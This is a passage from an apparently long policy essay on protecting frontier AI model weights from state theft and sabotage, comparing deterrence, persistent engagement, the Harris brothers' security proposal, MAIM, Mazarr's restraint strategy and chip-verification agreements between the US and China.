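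The thief also needs computing power. One copy of a stolen model might run on a modest number of chips, but a state that wants to use it for large-scale research needs many more. If each copy needs eight chips, a thief with 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies, while an owner with a million could run 125,000. The thief would then get only a tenth as much work from the same model. This limits what the thief gains, although even one copy might be enough for some purposes, such as finding a serious flaw in widely used software.

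Controls on chip exports therefore reduce the value of a theft before it happens. They are less useful as a threat, because a country that already can't buy the best chips has little to lose from another ban. The United States has also been inconsistent about them. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, though reportedly none had arrived by May 2026, because of Chinese restrictions. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo, urged Washington to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

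More penalties remain available against Chinese AI companies than against the Chinese state. Just Security cites the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it; a new sanctions order under emergency economic powers; and other designations, including a list of companies in which Americans may not invest. These could hurt a company that wants foreign customers and investors, but would do much less to a spy ministry's hacking unit.

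### Constant disruption instead of threats

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) that trying to make such threats credible is a mistake. Their ideas became the basis of what the US military calls persistent engagement.

They argue that deterrence succeeds when the adversary does nothing. That was a sensible aim for nuclear weapons, since an attack would be rare and unmistakable, and the threatened response would outweigh any possible gain. Computer networks are different because they constantly connect rivals, and there is always another flaw to exploit. Most operations fall well short of justifying war, and each may be minor, but together they can shift the balance of power. A government that waits for an intrusion before debating the punishment will always be behind.

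Fischerkeller and Harknett conclude that defenders should keep the initiative by continuously looking for the adversary's tools and footholds, including on foreign networks, and disrupting them before or during use. The adversary then has to spend its time repairing its own operations. US Cyber Command adopted this approach in 2018. Fischerkeller and Harknett don't deny that threats can prevent cyberattacks as destructive as armed attacks, so they can accept deterrence in the case of the cruise missile while rejecting it for theft.

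Salt Typhoon seems to support skeptics of deterrence, since the hackers carried on for years despite Washington's general warnings. A defender of deterrence could reply that the United States never seriously tried it, and that China made concessions when threatened with specific sanctions in 2015. Both readings fit the facts. Deterrence would require a government to keep up a credible threat through years of trade talks and changes of president, and the record since 2015 gives little reason to expect that.

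Fischerkeller and Harknett's theory fits distillation campaigns better than it fits weight theft. Distillation campaigns involve thousands of small acts, with new accounts replacing banned ones and gains that add up. A single theft of weights could matter enormously, so a defender who disrupts nearly every attempt might still lose them. The theory also depends on rivals being in constant contact through connected networks. A weight enclave with no outside connection removes much of that contact, and a spy who has to recruit an engineer has far fewer chances than a hacker looking for flaws.

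Disrupting a rival's operations can also make them harder to watch. If American hackers wreck a rival's servers, the rival learns that they were inside and will probably shut them out, and the project might then lose the warning it was relying on. Officials would have to decide each time whether stopping one operation is worth more than seeing the next, and this gets harder when several agencies share the same access.

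The government's current cyber strategy leans towards disruption. Its first pillar, "Shape Adversary Behavior", emphasises deterring adversaries through offensive cyber operations. CSIS points out that the strategy does not name China as a priority, although American intelligence agencies call China the most active and persistent cyber threat.

### The call for a declared strategy

In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues described what a national deterrence strategy, the measure their experts ranked first in importance, might contain. They argue that rivals may see little risk in attacking American AI companies because the United States has never said how it would respond. If it then responds harshly to a theft, it risks escalation without having given a warning that might have deterred the theft.

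The proposed strategy has two parts. A detailed, largely classified document would guide the agencies that have to agree on a response. A short, deliberately less specific public declaration would commit the United States to consequences such as economic sanctions and diplomatic measures if someone stole model weights or attacked AI infrastructure.

The proposal calls for researchers to work out principles for matching the response to the type of hostile act, rather than setting fixed thresholds. The principles would treat theft of weights, sabotage of infrastructure, attacks through suppliers and coercion of staff separately. The proposal also calls for lawyers to check which responses existing law allows, and for the strategy to settle how the government would act when the accused state denies responsibility. Sabotage and theft would probably need quite different responses, for the same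 reasons that the comparison with missiles is weak.

Keeping the public threat vague spares a president the embarrassment of promising a specific punishment and not delivering it, but it also makes it easier to do nothing. Given how the United States handled Salt Typhoon, a rival might assume a vague threat is empty. A modest automatic penalty, such as placing any company that uses stolen weights on the Entity List, might be more believable than a severe one that requires a new decision in the middle of trade talks.

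The deterrence strategy's first-place ranking rests on few scores and depends on how they were weighted. Fourteen people took part in the workshop, but the published average is only possible if nine of them scored this strategy. Four gave it 5 out of 5, two gave it 4, two gave it 3 and one gave it 2. Gekker and colleagues then converted the scores to a scale on which a 5 counts for 100 and a 4 for 10, which favours proposals that a few people consider essential. On the original scale, the deterrence strategy averages 4.0, while sharing intelligence about threats with AI laboratories, which came a very close second, averages about 4.3.

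Gekker and colleagues also note that no government office is responsible for producing such a strategy, and that publicly calling AI systems strategic assets might reveal to rivals how valuable and vulnerable those systems are. The second worry seems minor now that rivals have spent years trying to copy American models.

As of early December 2026, the government had published no policy on how it would respond to a theft of model weights. The closest thing is an April White House memorandum on distillation, which IAPS said needed specific ways to hold those responsible to account. Congress also has a proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The administration had not released its wider framework for advanced AI models by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). A classified deterrence strategy may exist, but with no public part, rivals have to judge American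 intentions from past cases. At the end of November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still urged Washington to treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

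## Would this approach make conflict between states more or less likely?

Harris and Harris interviewed special forces operators and intelligence specialists, who repeatedly told them that ordinary security could not protect a superintelligence project. The brothers therefore want a counterintelligence team that looks for threats inside and outside the project and attacks them from the first day. They also want US agencies to slow down China's AI projects.

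### Going on the attack

One argument for offence is that, according to all the top operators, nobody knows whether a capability works until they have used it against a real adversary. The Harris brothers also want offence to give the United States a long lead in which to learn how to control a superintelligence, which nobody yet knows how to do. Edouard Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that a country can gain such a lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down, but that speeding up adds risk because it brings superintelligence closer.

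Harris and Harris admit that slowing China down could lead to escalation. They write that a race for superintelligence could spread to every kind of warfare, even nuclear war, though they think each side would more likely sabotage the other's projects. They respond that the current path is dangerous too. Some of their sources, including former National Security Agency officers, thought that if an American laboratory got close to superintelligence, an adversary would most likely steal its model weights and sabotage its computers.

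This is a good argument for protecting the laboratories but a weak one for sabotaging Chinese projects. A threat deters theft only if the rival can avoid the harm by not stealing. In the earlier worked example with a high bar and retaliation of $90 billion, the thief expected to lose $5 billion. If the United States is going to inflict $40 billion of that harm anyway, stealing adds only $50 billion of harm, and the thief expects to gain $19 billion (50 − 30 − 1).

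The government could limit itself to spying on the units that target the project and disrupting their tools. This would provide the warning that the Harris proposal relies on. Sabotaging a rival's research has a different aim, winning the race. But a rival that finds American hackers in its networks may not be able to tell whether they are there to protect the project or to sabotage the rival's research.

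### How visibility could steady relations

Hidden attacks can make war more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing an enemy had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win. A government that can detect theft and sabotage is less likely to make this mistake.

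Blocking cheap attacks also makes officials less likely to mistake the cause of a fault. Jeremie Harris described a laboratory under attack whose staff notice only that a training run is full of bugs. If sabotage is cheap and hard to trace, officials may dismiss a real attack as bugs, or blame China for ordinary bugs.

Visibility can also give states a reason to hold back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) first models the race between the United States and China as a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In this model, cooperation gives the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage.

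The result can change if the game has many rounds and the players can detect sabotage. Suppose each country gets 3 points in a round when neither sabotages the other, and 1 point when both do. A country that secretly sabotages a cooperative rival gets 5, and the rival gets 0. Once either country detects sabotage, cooperation ends for good. If there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, each country does better by cooperating if the chance of detecting sabotage in a round is at least 11%. If the chance of another round is only 60%, the chance of detection has to be at least 67%.

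These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a level of visibility that deters a country from cheating early in a race may not deter it near the end, when it has less future cooperation to lose.

### How a high bar could provoke an attack

Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the project could not stay secret because its energy use would reveal it. They expect that China would speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project.

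Chinese officials would also have to guess what the security was for. A purely defensive project could have strong security too, but Harris and Harris say that superintelligence could give the United States a decisive and possibly permanent advantage. They also suggest looking for power struggles within the Chinese Communist Party that America could exploit to disrupt Chinese AI development. An official who read this would have good reason to see the secure site as part of a bid for dominance.

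Stopping theft could make a rival more desperate. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived. A state that expects to steal whatever its rival builds has less to fear from falling behind. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Governments are unlikely to leave their weights unguarded for this reason, but they should expect a dangerous reaction if their security works.

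The danger may be greatest before the security is ready. Weak security makes theft much more profitable, as the earlier example showed, so announcing a new site gives thieves a strong reason to act before it is finished. Saboteurs have a similar reason to act early.

A defender could also mistake a theft for the start of an attack. Thieves and saboteurs both study the site, recruit staff and break into networks, and a defender who waits to find out which they are gives a saboteur more time. During a crisis over Taiwan, for example, American officials might assume that thieves were saboteurs and retaliate, even though nobody had planned an attack.

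Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that states would start a war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. The risk would be higher if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself very quickly.

Whether this approach would make conflict more likely depends largely on whether China is already racing to build superintelligence. Harris and Harris think it is, citing a Chinese plan to invest one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, worth about $275 billion after adjusting for prices, and a report that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think China does not yet appear determined to race. The evidence Harris and Harris cite shows that China takes AI very seriously, but a country could spend that much without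 aiming for superintelligence. If Rendall and colleagues are right, an American project meant to beat China to superintelligence could prompt China to start racing.

### Staying vulnerable on purpose

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues against a Manhattan Project for AI because rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. The paper proposes using this threat of sabotage as a deterrent, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Rivals would start with covert operations that spoil training runs and could move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. A state that expects this might not try for dominance.

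The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because both would be destroyed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why this logic doesn't carry over to an AI race by itself. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

*(I + (1 − π)D)/π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of acting. With *π* at 50% and *I* at 1, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 raises the prize needed to justify a strike from 102 to 1,002, so a state has more reason to wait when war would be more destructive.

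In the same model's AI race, the size of the disaster does not affect a country's decision to race or wait, because waiting does not make the disaster any less likely when its rival may go ahead anyway. The threat of sabotage is meant to add the missing penalty for racing, since a country that raced would lose its project.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on rival states being able to damage each other's data centres, whereas Harris and Harris want sabotage to be difficult and traceable. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardened its AI development while refusing transparency and negotiations, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

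Strong security could also rule out the milder forms of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. This is a serious problem for combining the two strategies, because a state that could once have quietly spoiled a training run would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a data centre.

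The two strategies are closer on theft. Hendrycks and colleagues want to guard weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, but they think security that could stop a superpower is implausible and would escalate tensions. As the first section described, Edouard Harris doubts that anyone can set security precisely enough to stop rogue actors but not a superpower.

A project might instead protect its weights from everyone but leave its data centre exposed to sabotage by a state. The brothers' earlier argument about wrecked data centres implies that this would work only if MAIM prevented a race. Without a race, the owner of a wrecked data centre could leave the weights in storage instead of moving them to a less secure site.

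### Would threats of sabotage work?

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI progress is much harder to judge from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) underestimate how hard it is for states to observe each other's progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that, for MAIM to work, there has to be a level of progress that rivals can both detect and interrupt in time.

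Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line. The institute's David Abecassis objected that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. They reply that in most projections it would take months to years. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

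Vague threats can deter. But a failed power grid is obvious to everyone, whereas a data centre running autonomous research may look much like one serving customers. Spies would have to learn what was happening inside, which is hard because the United States can see so little of Chinese infrastructure.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat would deter anyone even if rivals could see each other clearly. In a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, they note that stopping an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival wreck it. If so, a state with even a 10% chance of escaping sabotage would do better to carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push a state towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. Rivals could also escalate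 further. This answer preserves some of MAIM's usefulness, but stability would then depend on states being willing to escalate, which is what the critics fear.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that many complaints about MAIM are really about racing to superintelligence, which would tempt states to sabotage each other under any policy. They add that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of losing its project may deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. This is an advantage over the Harris proposal, which fails if the defender cannot identify the thief.

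Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He fears both sides would watch each other almost to the point of paranoia. He also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it, so each needed forces that could survive an attack.

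Under his alternative, the United States would disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, keep up with China, improve its intelligence and prepare society for AI-related disasters. To reassure China, it would also formally promise not to attack Chinese AI progress, and ideally China would make the same promise. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want a resilient AI industry that can deter conflict without having to win the race.

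Mazarr shares the Harris brothers' belief in protection and intelligence but rejects their plan to slow China down. A country's strong security would probably look less threatening if it had promised not to sabotage anyone. Mazarr acknowledges that this promise would be hard to trust, and his strategy is most convincing if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly. If one country could suddenly leap ahead, a promise would do little to reassure its rival.

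### Why not seek an agreement?

Nathan Labenz, the brothers' interviewer, read their report as a warning against a national project. He was put off by the number of weaknesses to fix, the damage to American values and the concentration of power. He would rather try to rebuild trust with China, however unlikely that is to succeed, because he thinks people have far more in common with each other than with AI. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) also consider collaboration the rational American response to China's progress.

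Harris and Harris reply that none of the national security professionals they spoke to took cooperation seriously. They cite Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles and China's refusal to discuss its nuclear build-up. People who have spent careers countering China may be too pessimistic about a deal, but they have seen how hard such deals are to enforce. Harris and Harris therefore insist that any deal be verifiable.

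One idea is to put AI chips in sealed enclosures that reveal tampering, with a separate chip that checks what goes in and out. In 2025 Jeremie Harris strongly supported research on this but warned that such chips take a long time to design and manufacture. Edouard Harris's contacts doubted that any enclosure could resist a state with full control of it, even if the state had to break open a million of them to gain much computing power. He still thought the research deserved a few billion dollars.

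*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assessed 20 mechanisms and found that most of the highly feasible ones offered monitoring or administrative enforcement. The mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty were still in research and development, including meters that measure how much computing a chip does, methods for proving what training took place, and hardware off-switches.

Checking chips' locations is closer to being practical. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. Someone trying to cheat can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. The check can detect violations but not stop them, and it does not show what a chip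 is computing.

Recording a data centre's traffic could help with that. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway, so far only a schematic design, that captures the data moving into and out of a group of AI chips so that inspectors could check it later. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which reviews ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, considers only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Because of such problems, China might refuse to install even a gateway that worked perfectly.

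Access to chips could give states a reason to accept inspections. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international AI agency and an agreement under which only countries that follow its rules could import the most advanced chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas controlled nuclear goods have six to 59 manufacturers each. But Belfield expects building these institutions could take years or decades, and the incentive would weaken if China learned to make equally good chips.

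Two countries that agreed to limit training would still need security, because either could cheat by stealing the other's model, and location checks would not reveal the theft. Strong protection of weights would make the agreement safer to sign. Harris and Harris think a national project could help develop the tools for verifying such an agreement.

### When each strategy makes sense

The Harris approach is most attractive if China is already racing and neither side can check an agreement. The project would also have to close the easiest routes to theft before a rival reacted, and the rival would have to fear exposure more than it wanted the model. Even then, the government should keep counterintelligence separate from efforts to sabotage Chinese research, because if China is not yet racing, sabotage could create the danger the project is meant to address.

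MAIM would be preferable if building superintelligence were more dangerous than waiting, and if states could see each other's progress early enough to interrupt it with limited sabotage. It would be a terrible choice if the crucial progress took only days or if only missiles could stop it. Mazarr's strategy suits a slower transition, in which no single breakthrough decides the balance of power and both countries can safely promise restraint.

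An agreement would be best if both governments feared losing control of AI more than they feared each other, and if inspectors could detect cheating before it gave either side a decisive lead. The tools to verify a broad agreement on training do not exist yet. A narrower one could start with what existing technology can check, such as where each country keeps its most advanced chips.
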